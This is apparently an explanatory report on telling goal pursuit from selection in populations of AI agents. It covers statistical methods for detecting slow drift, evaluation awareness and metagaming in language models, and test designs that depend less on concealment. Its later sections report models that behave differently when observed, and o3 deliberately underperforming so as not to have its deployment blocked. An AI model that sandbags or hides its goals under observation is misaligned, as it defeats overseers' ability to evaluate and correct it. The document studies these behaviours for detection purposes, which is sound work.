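Without the logs, an observer could mistake fast selection for adaptation. Suppose a shortage crashes 50 of the 100 heavy users at once, and copies of the surviving programs replace them in proportion to how many of each type remain. Savers then make up two thirds of the pool, or about 133 programs, and idle capacity rises from 80 to 113 units in a single round. Slow adaptation can also look like selection, for instance if agents review their rules only once a month, so a long delay is weak evidence against a goal.

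**Presenting a new situation.** Selection can prepare a population only for conditions like those its ancestors met. The operator could add a command that borrows machines from another pool and announce it in a message the programs can read. Agents that want more idle capacity might use it in the next shortage. If selection alone explains the behaviour, use of the command would spread only after some program had tried it by accident and left more copies of itself.

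The test needs a new kind of situation, not just new numbers. In the market experiment, every round used different five-digit numbers, yet accuracy reached 94 per cent because an instruction to work step by step helps with almost any sum. Even in a new kind of situation, a sensible first response may come from abilities the language model learned in training rather than from a goal of the population. Agents that do have a goal may also fail because they do not understand the new command.

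Testing a system in conditions it has not met for a long time can also help distinguish selection from goal pursuit. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on which copies survived. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing these facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from all 100 at the start. Such losses fit selection, which preserves only what currently affects copying, but agents that learn can also forget.

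**Offering a later gain.** Suppose that 20 of the 200 programs do maintenance work, and that each leaves half as many copies as the others for five rounds and twice as many after that. Over the first five rounds, their ratio to the rest falls from 1/9 to 1/288. That leaves fewer than one maintenance program on average, so they will probably die out before the gain arrives. Agents that understood this arrangement could do maintenance from the start.

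In a pool of 20,000 programs, however, about 70 would survive the loss, and they would make up half the pool about eight rounds later. An observer who saw only the final pool would conclude that the population had accepted a loss for a later gain. The first five rounds are therefore the most informative, because during them maintenance declines under selection but may spread if agents are planning ahead.

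Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like planning if the same loss and gain have recurred many times, as they have for squirrels that bury nuts every autumn. The offer must therefore be new as well. A refusal does not rule out a goal, because an agent may be impatient or doubt that the gain will come.

Selection clearly disregarded the future in an earlier version of Hintze's population experiment. Models became parents in proportion to how few resources they used to train their successors. A mutant that hardly trained its successors took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. A breeder that looked one generation ahead would have rejected the mutant, because its successors could not copy themselves. The population died out in generation 18.

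The easiest way to detect a breeder is to announce a cut in advance, in a form the system has never encountered. If the share of savers rises after the announcement but before any shortage, the system is choosing copies for conditions that have not yet affected their survival. Making the same announcement at other times, without a cut, tests whether the message itself crashes heavy users. This method would miss a breeder that reacts only to present shortages, which an outside observer may be unable to distinguish from a crash rule with the same effect.

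### When the difference matters for prediction

Gardner argues that two accounts are equally valid for science where they make the same predictions. Biologists can describe a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as serving either its own genetic interests or the body's response to infection, because the cell's interests and the body's coincide. For the 200 programs, "the pool keeps 100 units idle" and "savers spread during shortages" both predict that idle capacity will return to 100 after a familiar kind of cut, provided that copying continues and the observer waits long enough. The consequences for other people can also be the same with or without a goal. Customers in the token market received wrong answers nine times out of ten, and they would have been no better or worse off if the agents had intended this.

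The accounts lead to different remedies. If an operator rewrote every prompt in the token market to demand careful working but kept the charge per token, the careful agents would go bankrupt first, and later rewrites would probably bring back the silent calculators. Charging for mistakes as well would change which prompts survive. Agents that wanted to save tokens might look for a way round the new charge, whereas selection would produce a workaround only if a rewritten prompt happened to contain one.

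## Detecting goals pursued slowly or across many components

A system may pursue a goal so slowly, or through so many components, that nobody notices a change from one day to the next. Suppose the forty agents are gradually building up idle capacity instead of holding it at 100 units. They add an average of 0.1 units a day, while random variation in the daily change has a standard deviation of one unit. Idle capacity then rises on 54 per cent of days instead of 50, a difference an observer could not spot by looking at a chart.

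### How long a small push takes to show

Over n days, the push adds 0.1n units. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so chance typically moves the total by only √n units. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm should report a push only if the total change exceeds 1.96√n units in either direction. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that limit, the push has to carry the total another 0.84√n units beyond it on average. With a push of δ standard deviations per period, the observer therefore needs

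$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.80}{0.1}\right)^2=784$$

That is more than two years of daily readings. By then, the push has raised idle capacity from 100 units to about 178. A push half as strong would take four times as long to detect.

Hourly readings would not help. The push in an hour is 24 times smaller than in a day, but the noise is only about five times smaller, so the observer still needs 784 days.

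A negative result can also conceal a large total change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Even if the average daily change over 784 days is exactly zero, the margin of error is 1.96/√784 = 0.07 units a day, so the agents could have added 55 units in total while chance removed the same amount.

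### When the observer does not know the goal

The figure of 784 readings applies only if the observer already suspects idle capacity. If the observer tests 1,000 candidate goals at the 5 per cent level, about 50 will look significant even if the system is pursuing none of them. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the 5 per cent among all the tests. This raises the threshold for each candidate from 1.96 to 4.06 standard deviations, and the number of readings needed rises to (4.90/0.1)², or about 2,400.

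Longer lists require few extra readings, since a million candidates would take about 4,000. The correction is also stricter than necessary when candidates overlap, as "more idle capacity at noon" and "more idle capacity at one o'clock" do. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a goal for next week can already show in tomorrow's state, so the observer can often leave out distant outcomes.

Correlated readings increase the number required. A busy spell may last several days, so each day's reading partly repeats the one before. If successive readings have a correlation of ρ that fades geometrically as they get further apart, n readings are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 triples the required 784 readings to 2,352, and a correlation of 0.9 raises them to almost 15,000.

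Kaplan faced a similar problem when testing language models. Two of his question sets each contained 30 questions in six wordings. He treated each set as 30 independent units instead of 180, because a model tends to answer different wordings of a question alike. He also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. An observer whose estimate of the standard error was half the true size would plan for only a quarter of the readings they needed.

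### Adding up many components

Now suppose that the pool has 100 agents and that the observer can record what each one contributes. Each agent has a push of 0.1 standard deviations and its own independent noise. Detecting the push by watching one agent would take 784 periods. If the observer adds up all 100 contributions, the pushes total 10, measured in standard deviations of one agent's noise, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 in the same units. The combined push is therefore one standard deviation of the combined noise, and the observer can detect it in about eight periods.

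This works only if the observer counts each agent's contribution in the right direction. If the goal requires half the agents to use more capacity and half to use less, their pushes cancel in a simple total. Guessing each agent's direction at random typically leaves a combined push of about 0.1, which is no better than watching one agent.

If the directions are unknown but stay the same, the observer can square each agent's average before adding, so that upward and downward pushes both count:

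$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{100}T\,\bar{x}_i^{\,2}$$

Here T is the number of periods and x̄ᵢ is agent i's average, in standard deviations. Without any push, Q averages 100 and exceeds 124 5 per cent of the time. The pushes add T to its average, so about 40 periods are enough for 80 per cent power. But a high Q shows only that something is moving the agents, and each might be drifting for a separate reason.

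A total also works badly when only a few components are moving. If ten of the 100 agents have a push, the total needs 784 periods again, whereas a sum of those ten would need about 78. Kaplan saw this kind of dilution in a preliminary experiment, where an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change although two of the seven clearly did. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise that assumes each component has a small chance of being affected and gives most weight to those that look affected.

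Replacing components does not affect the total if each new agent has the same push as the one it replaces. The total can then reveal a push even if no agent lasts long enough to reveal it alone. The squared test needs more periods if new agents push in new directions. If every agent lasts ten periods, the test has to start a new average at each replacement and needs about 130 periods instead of 40. Xie and colleagues also discuss a disturbance that moves around a network and affects one component at a time. Separate tests on each component can miss it, so the observer has to combine the evidence from all components in every period.

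### Watching continuously with a cumulative sum

These calculations assume that the observer fixes the number of readings in advance and tests once. An observer who checks at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous watching. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and it has four steps:

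1. Express each reading as x, the number of standard deviations above its usual average.
2. Choose the shift δ to look for, and calculate how much more probable the reading is with that shift than without it. For normally distributed noise, the natural logarithm of this ratio is δ(x − δ/2).
3. Add the result to a running total W, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

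In symbols,

$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\delta(x_n-\delta/2)\}$$

Suppose the observer is looking for a shift of one standard deviation, with a threshold of 5.07. Readings of −0.4, 1.3, 0.6, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 2.0 give running totals of 0, 0.8, 0.9, 2.5, 3.5, 3.9 and 5.4, so the alarm comes at the seventh reading, even though no single reading is extraordinary. The choice of δ matters because a test tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

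A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the average delay when the shift is present from the start:

| Average time between false alarms (periods) | Delay for a shift of 0.1 (periods) | Delay for a shift of 1 (periods) |
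|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 243 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 605 | 15 |

Cutting the delay from 784 periods to 243 brings many more false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the chance of at least one in 784 periods is about 54 per cent. At one per 10,000, that chance falls to about 7.5 per cent, but the average delay rises to 605 periods, which is much closer to 784.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the test with a simulated shift of 0.1 that begins at period 500. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the shift after 60 periods, while a threshold of 1 produces a false alarm at period 112. The 60-period delay was much shorter than average. Moustakides and colleagues calculate that a threshold of about 2 gives one false alarm per 1,000 periods and an average delay of around 243 periods.

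For low false-alarm rates, the delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{average time between false alarms})}{D}$$

where D is the average evidence per period after the shift, in nats. For normally distributed noise, D is δ²/2, which is 0.5 nats for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a shift of 0.1. Running 1,000 tests side by side, one for each candidate goal, would produce up to 1,000 times as many false alarms. To compensate, the observer has to raise each threshold by ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, which adds about 14 periods to the delay for the larger shift.

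No method detects a shift with the shortest delay for every possible starting time, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) points out. The review also describes T. L. Lai's extension of CUSUM to correlated readings, which compares how probable each reading is with and without the shift, given all the earlier readings.

### Common causes and ordinary trends

A common cause can look like a goal shared by many components. If customers send slightly fewer jobs every month, all 100 agents may leave more capacity idle without pursuing any goal. Shared fluctuations with no trend also weaken the test, because they do not cancel out across agents. If the noise of any two agents has a correlation of 0.1, detecting the combined push takes about 85 periods instead of eight, and adding more agents cannot reduce this below 78.

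*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gives an example of a common cause. The study compared the scores that several chatbots gave to the same items up to 25 days apart. For every model, scores from different days differed more than scores from the same day. The study attributes this extra difference mostly to a change in the order of the items, because it appeared in every model and a day's news could hardly change judgments of actions taken months or years earlier.

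The observer can remove common causes by comparing the pool with a second one that has the same customers and scheduler but different agents. Subtracting one pool's daily changes from the other's removes whatever the pools share. If they share 80 per cent of their noise variance, the observer needs 314 days instead of 784. If they share none, the subtraction doubles the noise variance and the observer needs 1,568 days.

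An ordinary trend in one pool is harder to remove. Riedl subtracted time trends from his guessing-game data so that they would not be mistaken for coordination. But if the goal itself produces a steady drift, subtracting the trend also removes the evidence for the goal. Differences in copying can also cause a steady rise, as they did among the savers.

A better test relies on the possibility that a goal has an end point. Suppose the system's supposed goal is 150 idle units. The observer starts the pool at 100 units on one occasion and at 200 on another. Under a trend, idle capacity rises both times, but under the goal it rises from 100 and falls from 200. If the system has the goal, the average changes from the two starts differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which the observer can detect with 392 days from each start. As in other perturbation tests, a fixed rule with the same end point would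 also pass.

### Registered predictions and held-out periods

An observer who searches old records for a pattern can choose the outcome, the direction, the starting date and the set of components after seeing the data. The Bonferroni correction cannot correct for these choices unless the observer knows how many combinations they would have been willing to try. Registering a prediction removes that freedom, because the observer writes down the outcome, direction, components, analysis and stopping rule before the new data arrive.

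Kaplan's experiment had a similar safeguard. After his preliminary run suggested that two kinds of behaviour had shifted most, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from the new questions.

Held-out periods serve the same purpose when the observer has to learn the goal from the data. For the 100 agents with unknown directions, 40 periods are enough to guess about 74 of the directions correctly. Summing the agents in the guessed directions gives a combined push of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 standard deviations, which takes about 34 more periods to confirm. This test needs about 74 periods in total, compared with 40 for the squared test, but it also shows that the agents kept pushing in the predicted directions.

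The held-out periods should come after the periods in which the observer first noticed the pattern, preferably with a gap between them. If the observer sets aside every second day instead, a busy spell will affect both halves of the data, and a pattern it produces by accident in one half can seem to be confirmed by the other. A common cause that lasts through both periods will still produce the pattern in both, so the observer also needs a comparison pool.

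### Measured drift in deployed systems

The best evidence of gradual change in aggregate influence comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025.

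Sharma and colleagues do not establish what caused the rise. New models came out at about the same time, but the kinds of users who gave feedback and users' trust in AI may also have changed. Users rated the affected conversations above average. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage this behaviour without anyone intending it, but the study does not show that such training caused the rise.

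Such a test can also require a lot of data. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. To detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 with 80 per cent power, an observer would need about 430,000 conversations from each period, which is more than most outsiders could collect.

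Other studies have found that deployed models change while keeping the same name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a Claude model's bias halved while another stayed the same, although Anthropic says it does not update an existing model's weights or configuration. The model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in June and in all later runs. The study concludes that how a company runs a model can cause such changes, even if the weights stay fixed.

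*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more abrupt change. In a test with GPT-4o as the evaluator, a measure of coupling averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, then was exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June. The study attributes this to a silent update by OpenAI, but the evidence is indirect, and an undetected fault could also produce such uniform zeros.

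Kaplan reviews earlier studies of drift in deployed models and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected. He measured this in his own experiment, but he induced the drift himself by training two small models on harmful advice. When one of them reasoned before answering, its answers appeared unchanged until 90 per cent of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so an observer who tested it only with reasoning on could have missed the drift.

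None of these studies tested whether the change served a goal. No published study seems to have followed many deployed agents for months, named an outcome in advance, and intervened to see whether their combined drift adapts.

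## Testing a system that responds to being observed

Every test described so far uses recorded behaviour to draw conclusions about behaviour at other times. If the forty agents restore 100 idle units after each of 20 cuts, the observer concludes that they would also do so if a machine broke down with nobody experimenting. This inference fails if the agents' policy depends on signs of observation. The test measures π(a | s, c = 1), the probability of action a in situation s when such signs are present, while the observer usually wants to know π(a | s, c = 0), the probability when they are absent. More test data makes the estimate of the first probability more precise, but it helps estimate the second only if the two are connected.

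If a system responds to being observed, a test can hide one of its goals or suggest a goal that plays no part in its ordinary operation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a language model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Reactivity, learned sensitivity and strategy

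Some changes under observation are harmless side effects of measuring. If the observer's recording program uses five units of capacity, idle capacity falls when recording starts, just as a cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures. The observer can estimate this effect and subtract it.

A system may also have learned to behave differently in test conditions. Suppose the forty agents often received bursts of identical jobs in the past, and careful routing rules for these bursts spread through the pool. The agents will then handle a test made of identical jobs carefully, without representing an observer or expecting the test to have consequences.

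A response is strategic if the system changes its behaviour because it expects the observer's conclusion to affect something it is pursuing. For example, the agents might keep 100 units idle during tests because the operator gives extra machines to pools that hold a reserve.

To test whether the agents respond to being observed, the operator could record idle capacity every day but announce the recording only on randomly chosen days. Because the recording program runs every day, it cannot account for a difference between announced and unannounced days. The comparison works only if the agents assume that nobody is recording on unannounced days, and it does not show whether their response is a learned habit or a strategy.

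### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a certain goal. A system without the goal passes the test 95 per cent of the time. A system with the goal passes 5 per cent of the time if it does not recognise the test, and 95 per cent of the time if it does. If it recognises the test with probability r, its overall chance of passing is 0.05 + 0.9r, and Bayes' rule gives

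$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\,(0.05+0.9r)}{0.1\,(0.05+0.9r)+0.9\times0.95}$$

A pass lowers the observer's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent if the system never recognises the test, but only to about 9 per cent if it recognises the test nine times in ten. A single pass at least halves the suspicion only if the system recognises the test less than about 44 per cent of the time.

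Recognition also makes failures less informative. A failure raises the probability that a system has the goal to 68 per cent if the test is never recognised, but only to 24 per cent if it is recognised nine times in ten, because most failures then come from systems without the goal.

Repeating the test helps only if the system could recognise it on some runs and not on others. If recognition is independent on each run, ten passes in a row reduce the suspicion that the system passes only when it recognises the test to about 4 per cent. If the runs are so alike that the system recognises either all ten or none, the suspicion stays at about 9 per cent.

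In this calculation, r is the chance that a system with the goal both recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response, so r cannot be estimated from recognition rates alone. A system that recognises 90 per cent of tests but adapts to only 10 per cent of those has an r of 0.09, and a pass then lowers the suspicion to 1.5 per cent.

### Measuring recognition in current models

Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish tests from real use, and researchers measure it in several ways. Li and colleagues ask models directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests, and asked 12 language models up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between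 0.76 and 0.89.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. But the questions may make the model suspicious, and nobody has checked that models answer them honestly. The result also depends on which model wrote the transcripts from real use, a factor that accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

Another measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during part of the training OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that this part of the training came before any safety training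 and included no alignment tests. The model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards, so the training may have changed how often it mentioned tests more than how well it could recognise them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer a broader category, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The reasoning counts even if it is mistaken, and even if the model is not in a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

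| Source of conversations | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model could identify almost every test when asked, yet its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming tests and in hardly any of the others. A low rate of mentions may mean that the model did not consider whether it was being tested, or only that it did not write this down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model does not always verbalise its awareness of being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found mentions in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from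 43 per cent in a version of GPT-5.5, but the fall alone does not show that the newer model recognises fewer tests.

Some researchers instead use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that distinguished the two in all six open models they studied. The signal barely correlated with what the models wrote, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested.

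A probe for evaluation awareness may also be detecting something simpler, such as the format of the prompt. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary requests in the layout of a benchmark, and a standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It also missed every test question written as casual conversation. When the training examples no longer linked layout to purpose, the probe misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the reformatted requests. The study shows that a high score on the standard probe is poor evidence of evaluation awareness. It does not show that models lack such awareness, because it used one fairly small model and a rough stand-in for conversational tests.

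### From recognising a test to acting on it

Recognising an evaluation often seems to have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap", a difference between contexts in how often they complied with requests, of more than 1 per cent. In one of the o3 environments, metagaming increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes the effects on behaviour as apparently modest.

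Metagaming can also vary separately from how often a model recognises a test of its preferences and then chooses against the stated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that this behaviour stayed rare in models descended from o3, although their metagaming increased. It was markedly more common in GPT-5.5, which did not metagame more than the later o3 models.

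But the effect is not always negligible. The September 2025 study found that o3's awareness of alignment tests affected how often it misbehaved. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to formally assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

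A small average effect is only partly reassuring, because r concerns systems that have the goal. If most models have no goal that a test would threaten, they have no reason to react to it, and their lack of reaction is weak evidence about how a model that has such a goal would behave.

### Designs that depend less on concealment

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely only on outside access. An observer without deeper access can still choose designs that work even if the system is good at recognising tests.

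**Long records of ordinary operation.** If the observer always records everything, there is no separate test for the system to recognise. Williams and colleagues approximate this before a model's release. They take the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. As the table shows, GPT-5.2 rarely mistook these conversations for tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in seven.

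The method was less successful at estimating how often each problem would occur. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. The method also relies on other models to recognise misbehaviour, partly from written reasoning that may not reveal it. Outsiders can use public conversations instead of OpenAI's own data, but the resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's data.

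Ordinary records also contain few informative situations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. In the example above, suppose the system mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary situations for tests, and the goal could show in its behaviour in only one situation in 100. The observer would then need about 4,200 situations, on average, to get as much evidence against the goal as from one pass on a test that the system never recognises.

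Instead of staging a disturbance, the observer can wait for machines to break down and check whether the forty agents restore idle capacity afterwards. But breakdowns are not random. If machines fail mostly during busy spells, idle capacity will recover when the spell ends, whatever the agents do. The observer should compare each breakdown with an equally busy spell that had none, or use failures with a cause unrelated to workload, such as a power cut. At two suitable failures a month, collecting 20 takes ten months, and the agents may have rewritten their rules many times by then. Accidents are also unlikely to include the most useful experiments, since no ordinary breakdown makes it useless to stop copies while leaving everything else the same.

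**Real consequences.** A test can be informative even if the system recognises it, provided that hiding the goal means achieving less of it. Suppose the agents are pursuing 100 idle units, and hide this by leaving idle capacity at 80 during tests. If tests take place on 1 per cent of days, the agents fall short of the goal by an average of 0.2 units. If tests take place on half of all days, they fall short by an average of 10. Agents that give most weight to the distant future might still hide the goal.

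Such tests also harm the observer, because the machines really are missing and customers' jobs run late. With a new AI model, the harm could be much greater. Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. They had another model imitate the responses of software tools instead. When the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real record 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without them. That is close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge could not tell the two apart, but the actions in these simulations had no real consequences.

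### Whether sensitivity to observation is evidence of a goal

A change in behaviour under observation is evidence of a goal only to the extent that systems with the goal show it more often than systems without it. If 80 per cent of systems with the goal change their behaviour when observed, and 60 per cent of systems without it do too, then by Bayes' rule, finding this change in a system raises the probability that it has the goal from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent.

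A system may respond to being observed without having a hidden goal, for several reasons. It may be reacting to the layout of a question, as Devbunova's probe did. It may also have learned from many graded tasks that reasoning about the grader leads to better answers. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), suggest a third explanation. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse. It could be that the model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test. But Anthropic also suggests that checking for a test may simply be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would run the same check in real use.

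A response that depends on what the observer will do with the result would be stronger evidence. In one of the o3 environments, the model is told that it is being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In another version, a score below the threshold blocks it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that the finished o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8 per cent of samples in this environment, compared with 1.7 per cent before the later stages of training. They think the consequences for deployment at least partly motivated this.

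The comparison of the two versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first version creates a conflict between answering well and being deployed, which gives any model more to reason about. The deliberate underperformance is better evidence, though it comes from an artificial situation in which the instructions stated the consequences.

For the forty agents, the observer could combine announced and unannounced recording with two consequences. In some months, the operator tells the agents that pools with a large reserve will receive extra machines, and in others that the results will affect nothing. Suppose the agents keep 100 units idle when the recording is announced and the results matter, and about 80 in the other three conditions. A habit of behaving differently under observation would appear in both kinds of month, so it does not explain this pattern. A fixed rule that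 responds to the two messages together could still explain it, and the observer would have to try new consequences to rule it out.

If the agents respond strategically, their response is evidence of a goal, but probably not the goal being tested. Agents that keep 100 units idle only when doing so earns them machines are more likely to be pursuing the machines than the idle capacity.
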